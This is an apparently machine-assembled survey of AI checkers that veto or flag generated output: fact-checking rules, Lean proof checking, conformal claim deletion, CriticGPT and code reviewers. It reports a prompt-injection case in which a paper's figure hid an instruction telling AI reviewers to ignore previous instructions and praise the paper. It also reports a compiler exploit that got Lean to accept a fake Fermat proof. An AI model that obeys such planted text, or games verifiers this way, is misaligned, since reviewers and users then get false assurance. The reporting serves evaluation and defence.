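# AI checkers that only reject or flag claims: design, evaluation and failure

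## What it means for an AI checker only to reject or flag

Many AI systems contain a checker, a component that reads another model's output and either stops it or marks it as wrong or unverified. The checker writes none of that output itself. The model it checks is called the generator, and the output may be an answer, a proof, a piece of code or a single factual claim. A checker that returns a verdict or a score, such as pass or fail, is often called a verifier, and one that states in words what is wrong is often called a critic. Checkers are now part of research assistants, coding tools and the submission systems of scientific conferences.

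Some systems answer scientific questions by retrieving passages from papers and having a language model write an answer that cites them. The citations often look more reliable than they are. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), a test of 14 language models on research reports, found that their links worked and led to relevant pages, but factual accuracy was the weakest point for every provider. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) added a second, much smaller model that reads each claim with its cited passage and decides whether the passage supports the claim. One answer stated that unsupervised fine-tuning (further training on unlabelled text) may need extra alignment training to perform at its best. The cited passage compared fine-tuning with document retrieval and never mentioned alignment, and no other retrieved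 passage supported the claim. The system therefore marked the citation as unverified and left the sentence unchanged for a person to review.

The claim about fine-tuning may well be true. This checker tests only whether a passage supports a sentence. Goo and colleagues ran it on 843 medical questions, each labeled with a study's yes-or-no conclusion, and its verdicts agreed with the labels barely better than chance.

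### The parts of a checking system

An error can enter at any of the five parts of such a system: the generator, the checker, the evidence the checker sees, the rule that turns the checker's verdict into an action, and whatever happens after a rejection.

A checker's accuracy can fall sharply when only the evidence changes. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) checked the same 293 claims twice with the same model as judge. In the first round, the system searched small stores of passages that human annotators had picked out. In the second, it searched some twenty million Wikipedia passages or, for claims from the web, large archives of web pages. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, though the largest drop was partly due to format, since the evidence for the web claims changed from the annotators' tidy answers to raw page text. For the Wikipedia claims,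 nearly all of the loss was on those where the right answer was "not enough information". The judge got 49 of those 65 claims right with the small stores, which often held nothing on the subject, but only 14 when the system searched all of Wikipedia, because it then found related pages and the judge returned a definite verdict.

The rule that turns a verdict into an action also causes errors. One claim in the study was that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The judge had the right passage and concluded in its written reasoning that the passage refuted the claim, but then gave the verdict "supported". A validation rule found no passage supporting that verdict and changed it to "not enough information". In the small-store round, 34 claims with a definite answer received that label, and the judge had complete evidence for 33 of them. It had declined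 to decide on 15 of the 33, and the rules had overturned a definite verdict on the other 18. Someone who saw only the final label would probably have assumed that the search had failed to find the evidence.

Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, distinguishes reaching a verdict from having the authority to commit the system to it. Commercial code review tools show that a team can change a checker's authority without changing the checker. In Anthropic's *Code Review*, several AI agents read a proposed change to a program (a pull request) and post comments on it. The check always ends as "neutral", so it never blocks the change. But the output also includes a machine-readable count of serious findings, and a team can write a short script that refuses the change whenever the count is above zero. GitHub's reviewer, Copilot, also only comments by default. Since September 2026, according to GitHub's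 *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), administrators can let its approval count towards the approvals a change needs.

People sometimes review a checker's flags before acting on them. The machine-learning conference ICLR (2026) ran an automated reference checker over its submissions to find citations of papers that do not exist. The checker had a significant false positive rate. For example, it would flag a real paper if the citation translated its non-English title. Area chairs therefore looked at the flags first, program chairs checked them again by hand, and at least three people had reviewed each flagged submission before the conference rejected any. Authors could still appeal. ACL, a computational linguistics conference, also had experts review every flag before it rejected papers that it had already accepted, over 100 of which cited non-existent literature. When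 no person reviews the checker's output, the rejection often goes back to the generator, which tries again.

### Veto, flag and abstention

A veto is a rejection that blocks the output. A flag marks something as wrong or unverified and leaves the decision to someone else. The two differ most when the checker errs. A wrong veto removes a good sentence, and the reader may never learn that it existed, while a wrong flag wastes a reviewer's time. If nobody reads the flags, though, flagged errors still reach the reader.

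An abstention is the absence of a verdict. Xu traces the idea to a 1957 rule for character recognition, under which a machine should decline to classify a character when no reading of it is probable enough. Xu also separates two reasons for declining that many systems lump together. The evidence may be too thin, in which case a further search may help, or there may be good evidence on both sides, in which case more searching will not remove the conflict.

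A checker may also return nothing because it crashed or ran out of time. Pavlíček and colleagues count such failures separately from the judge's abstentions. *VerifierBench* (2026), a test of checking programs that AI models write, also has a category for runs without a valid decision. But if a program catches its own internal error and returns "fail", the benchmark counts that as a valid decision, so a broken check can be recorded as a rejection.

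Designers of a checker must choose how much proof a rejection needs. *FinVerify* (2026), a framework for checking AI agents in finance, uses a gate that rejects a claim only when a deterministic check proves a violation, and accepts it only when every required check passes. The gate abstains if a check cannot finish or if the only objection comes from a learned model.

The system still has to handle the abstention. A fail-closed design treats missing evidence or a technical error as non-approval, but plenty of software does the opposite. On GitHub, a required check counts as passed if it reports "skipped" or "neutral", which is why *Agentic process evidence* (2026) says that a check on an agent's records must report failure in order to block anything. If a team required a check from a reviewer designed to report only "neutral", that check would never stop a change.

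People can just as easily read too much into an abstention. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) built a checker that traces the numbers in AI-written papers back to the files the experiments produced. In two samples of numbers that the checker had failed to certify, human annotators judged 57% and 72% to be traceable. A system that treated "not verified" as "false" would have rejected more of these numbers wrongly than rightly.

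### Rankers and editors

A ranker picks the best of several answers. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, distinguish this from verification, which accepts or rejects each answer independently against a standard of correctness. If the generator writes five wrong answers, a ranker still returns the one it scores highest, while a checker can reject all five. The same scoring model can do either job, ranking answers by their scores or checking each score against a minimum. Neither ranking nor checking supplies a right answer that the generator never wrote, a limit that *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) states for verifiers, critics and rankers.

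Unlike an editor, a checker that only rejects or flags does not rewrite the work. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026) gives a reason to keep the two roles apart. The checker in that design can read the work but cannot change it. If it quietly repaired faulty code and then recorded a success, the log would no longer show whether the original work had passed or the checker had fixed it. The checker would also be approving its own work.

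Real checkers sometimes edit as well as flag. Before the citation guard that Goo and colleagues built flags a claim, it looks for another retrieved passage that supports it. In one case, the sentence was about attacks that reveal leaks, but the cited passage covered only how word embeddings (numerical representations of words) learn from potentially sensitive data. A simple word-matching program proposed a passage about such attacks, the verifier confirmed that it supported the sentence, and the guard changed the citation to that passage without changing the sentence. This is a mild form of editing, and the second check provides some protection against bad repairs, but the model that approves the repair is the same one that rejected the original citation.

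### What can serve as a checker

Some checkers are purely mechanical. A proof assistant is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. Unit tests run code on prepared inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, so they miss any fault those inputs do not trigger. Stroebl and colleagues therefore class proof checkers as oracles and unit tests as imperfect verifiers.

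A fixed rule can be very simple. For some question sets, *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) accepts an answer only if it matches the reference answer exactly, and for mathematics it uses a program that recognises when two differently written expressions are equal. The rule in Alfaqeeh and colleagues is more complex. It takes a number from the paper along with the words around it, looks for the same value in the result files, and scores each match by how much the words attached to it overlap with the paper's wording. It then repeats the scoring with up to ten slightly altered values as decoys. The checker certifies the number only if its score clears a threshold and beats every decoy. In one paper, the value 0.1000 matched 24 entries in the agent's files, and a plain search for the value would have accepted it. The checker did not certify it, because the best match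 was a configuration setting and scored too low. Annotators agreed with the checker on 78 of the 85 numbers it certified.

The remaining checkers are language models. Some were trained for the task, like the small citation model in the opening case. Others are general-purpose models with prompts that specify what to judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same guide and evidence as their annotators, it recovered more of the traceable numbers than the fixed rule did but also accepted about three times as many misattributed ones. Model checkers can also differ widely in which outputs they flag, as Goo and colleagues found for citations.

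### Counting a checker's errors

A checker can be wrong in two ways. A false acceptance is a wrong output that it lets through, and a false rejection is a correct output that it rejects or flags. The usual measures build on these. The catch rate, also called recall, is the share of wrong outputs that the checker rejects or flags. Precision is the share of its rejections or flags that are justified. Coverage is the share of all outputs that get past it. (The last word needs care in the literature. Some authors use it for the share of cases on which a tool gives any verdict at all.)

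Suppose a generator writes 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false, and the checker catches 80% of the false claims but wrongly rejects 10% of the true ones. A 10% share of false claims is plausible for cited reports, because *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites benchmark results from 2025 in which 78% to 94% of research agents' citations were accurate.

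| | Checker passes | Checker rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| False claims | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 830 | 170 | 1,000 |

The checker rejects 170 claims, 80 of them rightly, so its precision is 80/170, or 47%. It still lowers the error rate from 10% to 2.4%, because only 20 of the 830 claims that pass are false. Coverage falls to 83%. These figures assume a veto, which removes rejected claims. If the checker only flags, all 1,000 claims still reach the reader, including the 100 false ones, and the 2.4% error rate applies only to the unflagged claims.

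Checking lowers the error rate only if the catch rate is higher than the share of true claims that the checker rejects, so a catch rate of 80% doesn't by itself show that a checker is useful. A checker that rejects 80% of claims at random also catches 80 of the 100 false claims, but 20 of the 200 claims it leaves are false, so the error rate is still 10%. A checker that rejects every claim catches 100% of the errors but leaves nothing to read. The main score in *VerifierBench* amounts to the catch rate minus the share of true claims rejected, averaged over tasks. The checker in the table would score 80 minus 10, or 70, and the other two would score zero.

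Real checkers differ in this way. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested language models on a mixture of real and fake references. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 each caught about 91% of the fakes, but DeepSeek-V3.2 also flagged 70% of the real references, compared with 15% for Opus.

Precision depends on how common errors are. If only 20 of the 1,000 claims are false, the same checker catches 16 of them and wrongly rejects 98 true ones, so its precision drops to 14%. Kim and colleagues arrive at a similar figure for conference papers. If 2% of references are fake, even the most precise independent tool they compared is right in only about 16% of its flags.

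The way abstentions are counted can also change a checker's catch rate. Kim and colleagues' own tool gives a verdict on 86% of references. Its catch rate is 82% if the undecided references count as passed and 99% if they are excluded.

This leads to three views of how useful such checkers are. The first is that a veto is enough, because an error that is stopped does no harm and the generator can always try again. The second is that checkers reject too many correct claims to decide anything, so their flags should only advise. The third is that the errors an imperfect checker misses limit what any amount of checking can gain. These views differ on how much a system can safely rely on the verdict of a checker that is sometimes wrong.

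## The case for a veto

A veto is easiest to defend when the checker never passes an error. Every answer that reaches the user is then correct, and the checker's only possible mistake is to reject a correct one. If the generator can try again, that mistake means one more attempt. Stroebl and colleagues doubt that repeated attempts gain much with ordinary checkers, but they agree that false rejections are less of a problem with proof checkers, since the generator can keep going until a correct proof passes.

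### What a false rejection costs

Suppose the generator gets a question right with probability p, and the checker accepts a correct answer with probability a. An attempt ends the search only if the answer is correct and the checker accepts it, which happens with probability pa. If the attempts are independent, the expected number of attempts is 1/(pa).

With p = 0.3 and a = 0.9, this gives 1/0.27, or 3.7 attempts. On average, the checker rejects 2.6 wrong answers and 0.1 correct ones before accepting one. If a is halved to 0.45, the checker rejects more than half of all correct answers and the expected number of attempts doubles to 7.4, but every answer it accepts is still correct. The generator alone is right 30% of the time, and this gain in accuracy takes a bit more than seven times the computation.

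Most systems stop after a fixed number of attempts, and the user gets no answer if the checker rejects them all. With a limit of ten attempts, an answer passes the first checker 95.7% of the time and the stricter one 76.5% of the time. Allowing twenty attempts with the stricter checker raises that to 94.5%.

The formula uses a single p, but p usually varies between questions. If half the questions have p = 0.59 and the other half p = 0.01, the average is still 0.3, but with a = 0.9 the expected number of attempts, averaged over the questions, is about 56. False rejections also may not be random. If the checker always rejects a certain form of answer and the generator always writes in that form, new attempts won't help. Stroebl and colleagues mention the extreme case, a checker that rejects every correct solution, and say it is unclear whether this happens in practice. The calculation also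 assumes that the checker never accepts a wrong answer. If it sometimes does, each extra attempt is another chance for one to get through.

### How a proof assistant checks a proof

Proof assistants such as Lean come closest to this ideal. In Lean, a theorem is a precise specification, and a proof is code that has to meet it. A person or machine writes the proof using shortcuts called tactics. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* gives the example of the tactic "decide", which proves by calculation that 2 + 2 is not 5 and fails on the false claim that 1 is not 1.

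Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* describes how Lean then works at two levels. A large, extensible part expands the shortcuts into a minimal logical language, and a small part, the kernel, checks the expanded proof step by step. A faulty tactic can waste time, but it shouldn't get a false theorem accepted, because the kernel checks whatever the tactic produces. For the same reason, nobody has to trust the AI model that wrote the proof.

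Instructions hidden in a proof also can't sway the kernel, because it only tests whether each line follows from the lines before it. They are a real risk when the checker is a language model. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a published paper containing a hidden instruction for any AI reviewer to ignore its previous instructions and review the paper favourably. The instruction was in one of the figures, in tiny type that matched the colour of the graph.

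By a mathematician's standards, the kernel makes many false rejections, because it rejects any proof with a missing step, even one that any expert could fill in. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees spent four years on it and ended up "99% certain" that it was right. Hales launched a project in 2003 to have a machine check the proof, and it finished in 2014.

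AI models have made this kind of rewriting much easier. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. He published about 17 million lines of Lean code, too many for a person to read, instead of a conventional paper. According to the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through the checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day. Lean's kernel also has several versions, written in different programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to affect them all.

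### What Lean does not check

The kernel verifies that a formal statement has a valid proof, but it cannot check whether the statement means what its author intended. In Lean, for instance, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who forgets this could state a theorem about differences that is trivially true in Lean but false in ordinary arithmetic, and the kernel would correctly accept the proof.

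The kernel's result also depends on what the proof assumes. In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits got Lean's editor to display its mark of approval for a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that Lean allows a proof to run compiled code and use the result without checking it. For a request for one character at an impossibly distant position in a piece of text, the compiled code returned the whole text, while Lean's logical definition gives an empty one. This is a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. The kernel worked correctly, but the proof also assumed that the compiler is right, and a standard command that lists a proof's assumptions revealed this. Lean's developers merged a first fix about three hours after the report and fixed the remaining mismatch within five days.

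The Lean Language Reference groups unreviewed AI proofs with malicious ones and recommends stricter checks for high-risk cases. In the strictest check, a person writes the theorem statement in a trusted file. A tool called comparator then builds the submitted proof in isolation, rechecks it with the kernel, and confirms that it proves exactly that statement. Users must still trust Lean's logic, the kernel, the tool and its isolation, and the person who wrote the statement.

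The mathematician Kevin Buzzard has reduced this to four questions about any proof "checked in Lean". Is the statement the right one, does the code compile, does it prove exactly that statement, and does it exploit a flaw in Lean? The Riemann proof did well on all four, according to Xataka. Its statement takes one line and comes from Lean's shared library of mathematics, so Alpöge didn't write it. Dozens of people compiled the code, comparator confirmed that it proves that statement, and every available kernel accepted the proof, which uses only Lean's three standard assumptions.

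A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow, does not correspond to the accompanying paper. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does capture a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Even so, the Lean certificate does not guarantee the proof in the paper. The post *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* offers a wager that within a year a flawed AI-written proof will pass comparator and take experienced Lean users at least two days to recognize as flawed.

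A proof assistant can still let a false claim through if the claim was mistranslated into the formal statement being proved. The defence is that checking the translation is a small task for a human. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) points out that the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is short, while its proof runs to hundreds of pages, so checking the translation takes far less work than checking the argument. It also concedes that a valid proof of a wrong statement is worse than no proof. The defence seems right for famous problems, whose statements many people have examined, but it is weaker for a new result with long definitions that only its author has read.

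### The withdrawn manuscripts

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, written by an unreleased model. Only about 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), and in November the Xena Project, Buzzard's blog, put the share of papers at about 45%. Within a day of the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch reported that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and with it a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, some of which needed repairs to their proofs.

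It is unclear whether any of the three had a Lean proof. The kernel would have rejected an argument that failed because of a wrong sign, so either nobody had formalised the argument, which seems more likely, or the Lean code differed from the paper, as it did for Navier–Stokes. OpenAI had warned at the release that results without a Lean proof might contain errors. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the mistake, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI.

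Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). In effect, he is asking for a veto on manuscripts without a Lean proof, which would have held back more than half of the results. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the collection to turn out correct or fixable. If he is right, most of those rejections would have been false. But they would have been temporary, since OpenAI says it will keep adding Lean proofs, and the average result had taken the equivalent of about three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro. The veto would have caused a delay, but it would have stopped both the manuscript with the sign error and the two others that were built on it before anybody caught the mistake.

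### Models propose, checkers dispose

The same division of labour can work outside mathematics wherever a program can test an answer. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue that a language model is a rich but unreliable source of ideas, so it should propose candidate plans for external checkers to test. The checkers compare each plan with a model of the task and send back objections until one passes. If the checkers are sound, meaning that they never pass a faulty plan, the system never returns one, however poor the language model is. A language model can judge softer requirements, such as style, because only the hard requirements need sound checkers.

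Their evidence came from planning puzzles. With a standard plan-checking program as critic, GPT-4 reached correct plans for 82% of block-stacking problems and 70% of package-moving problems within 15 rounds. When the researchers disguised the block-stacking problems by renaming the objects and actions, the figure fell to about 10%. The checker was just as sound on the disguised problems, but p was very low, and a veto does not raise p by itself.

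The paper's low estimate of what language models can do alone reflects the models of 2024, but the argument for external checkers doesn't depend on that estimate. Alpöge's proof came from a far stronger model, and mathematicians still accepted it because Lean verified it, rather than because Claude judged it correct.

### Fixed checks on sources and quotations

No proof kernel can check ordinary prose, but some questions about it have exact answers. A program can look up whether a cited paper exists, whether its authors and year match the record, and whether the quoted words appear in the text. Checking that papers exist has become more useful as fabricated references have spread. An audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, found that about one in 277 papers from early 2026 cited a paper that does not exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023.

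Even this check involves some judgement. Topaz's team used AI to separate fabrications from harmless differences, such as an informally abbreviated title, which a strict comparison would have rejected. A real paper, quoted accurately, may still not support the sentence that cites it, as with the misplaced citation about fine-tuning. A fixed check can therefore be close to sound for its narrow question and still let many false claims through.

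Requiring many such checks in a row can hurt performance and use more model calls. Pavlíček and colleagues tested a search procedure that breaks a claim into steps. In their example, "The founder of Acme was born in France", the procedure first asks who founded Acme. The model must answer with a supporting quotation, and the name goes into the next question only after a program finds the quotation in the source. This procedure scored 14 to 23 points below a single plain search on the same claims and used eight to ten model calls per claim, compared with about one for the plain search. Part of the loss comes from the scoring, because a broken chain counted as a failure even when the judge still reached a verdict. But chaining checks also causes some loss, because if each of four checks passes a valid step 90% of the time, all four pass only 66% of the time.

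### Rules that overturn a verdict

The fact-checking system in the same study also applies a veto at the end. After the judge has read the evidence and given its verdict, four rules test whether the verdict has the backing it needs:

- A "supported" or "refuted" verdict needs at least one passage that the judge itself marked as pointing the same way, with a confidence of 0.6 or more.
- A "supported" verdict also needs the judge to report that the evidence covers everything the claim asserts.
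- If the judge marked passages as pointing in opposite directions, the verdict must be "conflicting evidence", and that verdict needs passages on both sides.
- If the claim contains a reporting word such as "said" or "declared", a second model call examines whether the evidence establishes who made the statement, what it was and when.

A verdict that fails a rule becomes "not enough information". With the small stores of hand-picked evidence, this happened to 24 of the 293 claims.

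| Rule | Verdicts overturned | Had been right | Had been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching passage | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Coverage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflict | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Reported statements | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 24 | 10 | 14 |

Pavlíček and colleagues score the rules by accuracy, and by that measure the rules do slight harm. The number of correct verdicts fell from 220 to 215, because the rules changed ten right verdicts to "not enough information", and that label was correct for only five of the wrong verdicts they changed. Someone who wants a veto would instead count the 14 wrong verdicts the rules stopped and the 10 right ones they withheld. The rules also did better than chance, since 42% of the verdicts they overturned had been right, compared with 75% of verdicts overall.

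Most of the damage came from the rule on reported statements. Only this rule calls a language model again, and a crude word list triggers it. The claim that 35% of revenue in Nigeria "goes to states" triggered it because the program treated "states" as a verb. The other three rules alone would have overturned 14 verdicts, 11 of which were wrong.

These figures don't hold for other models, however. When ten different judges read identical evidence under the other three rules, half of the 114 overturned verdicts had been right. The net effect ranged from a gain of four correct verdicts to a loss of fifteen. A rule that checks a model's own reports depends on how accurate those reports are, and the worst result came from a judge that often reported incomplete coverage for claims it had correctly called supported.

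The calculation based on repeated attempts also doesn't apply here, because the system doesn't try again. An overturned verdict is final, so a false rejection loses a correct answer. Five of the overturned verdicts contradicted the judge's correct reasoning, as with the Labor Day claim. The rule could only withdraw these verdicts, whereas a program that took the verdict from the judge's assessment of the passages would have got all five right.

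### Deleting claims until the rest are correct

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applies the veto to individual claims within an answer. The method deletes doubtful claims and offers a statistical guarantee about the rest. It draws on conformal prediction, a family of techniques that turn any confidence score into a guarantee by testing it on labelled examples.

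The system splits an answer into separate claims and gives each a confidence score, for example by asking the model the same question several times and counting how often the claim appears in the answers. It then deletes every claim that scores at or below a threshold. Choosing the threshold is difficult because language models' confidence scores are often badly calibrated.

To choose the threshold, people label every claim in a set of sample answers as true or false. Each answer's smallest safe threshold is the lowest one that removes all its false claims. Say an answer contains five claims with scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30, and only the one at 0.70 is false. Its smallest safe threshold is 0.70, which also removes the two true claims that scored lower. An answer with no false claims has a smallest safe threshold of zero.

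With n labelled answers and an error allowance α, the method sorts the n safe thresholds from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For 99 answers and an allowance of 10%, that is the 90th smallest, since 100 × 0.9 = 90. If a new answer comes from the same source as the 99, its unknown safe threshold is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 positions among theirs. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th smallest, in which case everything left in the answer is true.

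The guarantee holds however bad the confidence scores are. Poor scores make the system delete more, so, as in the formula for attempts, a weak checker reduces output but leaves the error rate unchanged. A stricter allowance also makes the system delete much more. At 1%, the same 99 labelled answers require the 99th smallest threshold, which is the largest, so a single very confident falsehood in one sample answer sets the threshold for all future answers. In tests on biographies, short factual questions and mathematics problems, Mohri and Hashimoto could guarantee correctness at levels of 80% to 90% while keeping most of the original output.

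Later work has dealt with some of the gaps. The 90% guarantee is an average over all questions, so a system could do much worse on obscure topics and make up for it on easy ones. In *Large Language Model Validity via Enhanced Conformal Prediction Methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) adapt the guarantee to the type of question and openly weaken it where a strict guarantee would delete too much. In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) address reasoning, where deleting one step can leave later steps without support. Their method maps which steps depend on which and keeps a step only if the steps it relies on are also kept. On mathematics problems it reached 90% under this stricter standard and kept at least 80% of the claims.

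With a 10% allowance, up to one answer in ten may still contain a false claim. The guarantee covers only one answer per question, drawn in the same way as the labelled samples. If the system discarded answers that came out too short and asked for new ones, the answers that finally passed would no longer resemble the samples, and the 90% guarantee would no longer hold.

### Few sound checkers and thin answers

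The main objection to relying on vetoes is that sound checkers are unavailable for most domains, as Stroebl and colleagues note. No program can establish whether a treatment is worth its side effects or whether a historian has read a letter correctly. When a veto works by deleting claims, it can also leave very little of the answer. A biography cut down to a name and a nationality meets the guarantee, and so does an empty answer.

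Defenders can reply that the set of checkable questions is growing. Ten years ago, a team of specialists needed many years to write a formal proof of a major theorem, and AI models now write millions of lines of Lean for one. Many practical tasks also have a checkable part. For example, a program can veto travel plans that don't fit the budget or timetable, even if people disagree about the hotels. This reply is good but limited, because the dispute is often about a part that the program can't check, such as whether a report with flawless citations reaches the right conclusion.

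Deleting claims makes answers thinner, so how much to delete depends on how much harm a false claim does. If a false claim does as much harm as a true one does good, a system should keep any claim that is more likely true than not. If it does ten times as much harm, the system should delete every claim with less than a 91% chance of being true, including many that are right. That threshold may well be justified for a dosage table. But if a researcher wants a first list of ideas and will check each one anyway, a false claim takes a few minutes to check, and a veto would mostly remove ideas worth reading.

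## The case for flags that only advise

Flags would suit the researcher with a list of ideas better than a veto would. The general argument is that a fallible checker should inform the person making the decision, since that person often knows things the checker doesn't, and should raise a flag only when it is probably right. The flag also has to give the reader something to check. A programmer who sees a score of 0.3 learns only that something may be wrong in 200 lines of code, but needs just a minute to confirm or dismiss a comment that line 40 can divide by zero.

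### Detecting a flaw and explaining it

A model that can tell a bad answer from a good one can't always explain what is wrong with the bad one. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) measured this gap at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained language models to summarise one aspect of a text, judge whether a summary had a flaw, and describe the flaw. In one example, a summary set a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the setting was a video game.

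Their test compares two ways of using a model to choose between two of its own answers. In the first, the model scores both answers for flaws, and the one with the better score wins. In the second, the model writes a critique of each answer, people judge how serious each criticism is, and the answer with the less serious criticism wins. If the first method picks better answers, the model's scores reflect problems that its critiques leave out. Scoring did pick better summaries, by about the same margin for large models as for small ones. Critiques worked better than scores on six-digit addition and reading-comprehension questions.

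Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might give a summary a low score because it recognises the style of a writer whose work often has flaws, without finding any flaw in that summary. A system that rejects summaries could use such scores if they were accurate on average, but a person given one as advice would have no specific flaw to check.

The critiques still helped people find flaws in summaries. Some labelers searched with eight model-written critiques on screen, and others searched without any. When the writer of a summary had deliberately hidden a flaw, 45% of assisted labelers found it, compared with 27% of unassisted ones. The writers also judged whether each criticism was valid, to check whether labelers were accepting anything the model suggested. They judged 73% of the unassisted labelers' criticisms valid, and 71% of the assisted labelers' criticisms.

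### CriticGPT

Two years later OpenAI applied the idea to code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model of the GPT-4 family that attaches comments to passages of a program. Training it required people to rate critiques, but they often couldn't tell whether an obscure complaint was right or whether a critique had missed a more serious problem. The researchers therefore paid contractors to plant bugs, so that every program had at least one known fault.

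To create training data for CriticGPT, contractors added subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written and explained each bug as if they had found it in a review. In one example, a function should have returned several separate empty lists, but the altered version returned the same list several times, so changing one would change them all. The contractors had to confirm that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, and then ranked several critiques of the altered code. A reward model learned from these rankings to predict which critiques people would prefer, and reinforcement learning trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse.

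Critics that wrote more comments caught more bugs but also invented more. McAleese and colleagues made this trade-off adjustable by searching over 28 samples for each program and picking the critique with the highest total of the reward model's score and a fixed bonus for each passage commented on. If one critique has two comments and a score of 1.0, and another has five comments and a score of 0.7, a bonus of 0.05 per comment favors the shorter one by 1.10 to 0.95, while a bonus of 0.2 favors the longer one by 1.7 to 1.4. The standard setting gave about four comments per program. The researchers say they don't know which setting would help people most.

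On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one in 63% of cases. The figure was over 80% for planted bugs, but CriticGPT had mostly trained on bugs of that kind. The human critics had a median of five years of Python experience and spent around 50 minutes on each program. However, they invented far fewer problems than CriticGPT did.

Some contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. They often deleted comments and rarely added any. Together, the contractors and CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer that didn't exist. The contractors mainly checked CriticGPT's comments, which is a good use of their time if dismissing a false comment is quicker than finding a real bug.

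CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a first rater had called "flawless". A person rechecked each answer it flagged, and in 24% of cases substantially lowered the rating because of the problem. In a separate check without critiques, second raters lowered the ratings of 6% of the "flawless" answers by as much. About three quarters of the flags therefore made no great difference, but checking them was still a more efficient way to find bad answers than rating everything again.

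### When a comment is worth making

CriticGPT worked on short pieces of code and couldn't open other files. OpenAI's later reviewer works on whole projects, and its developers had to decide how often it should comment. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, argue that people stop using a slow or noisy safety tool, so the reviewer should give up some catch rate in exchange for precision. They want to raise comments with the highest expected value:

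p × S − V − (1 − p) × F

A comment is worth making when its expected value is positive, which means p is greater than (V + F)/(S + F). Here p is the probability that the comment is right, S is what a right comment saves, V is the effort of checking the comment, and F is the extra damage from a false alarm.

If a true flag saves 60 minutes, checking any flag takes 5 and a false alarm wastes another 10, a flag is worth raising when its chance of being right is above 15/70, or about 21%. A checker that flags errors only when it is probably right is therefore too cautious, because a comment with a 30% chance of being right saves the reader 6 minutes on average. The threshold falls to 3% for a bug that would waste a 480-minute working day and rises to 94% for one that would waste only 6 minutes. Even a correct comment wastes the reader's time if it takes 5 minutes to check and the typo it points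 out would have wasted only 3. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a spelling mistake in a comment in someone's personal research notebook.

The rule applies to each comment separately. A reviewer whose comments are right half the time may still make many that have only a 10% chance of being right, and dropping those would improve it. Applying the rule requires a fairly good estimate of p, and language models' confidence scores are often poor. It also requires an estimate of S, which depends on what the code is for. OpenAI therefore lets teams set the reviewer to report only the most certain and critical problems, or as many as it can find.

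### OpenAI's reviewer in use

Most earlier AI reviewers saw only the changed lines and perhaps some code around them. That is fast, but whether a change is correct can depend on a function in another file. With only the changed lines, GPT-5 found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. When the researchers let it search the whole repository and run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms, and training it specifically for review improved it further. By contrast, adjusting the length bonus in CriticGPT's search could only reduce missed problems by adding false alarms, or the reverse.

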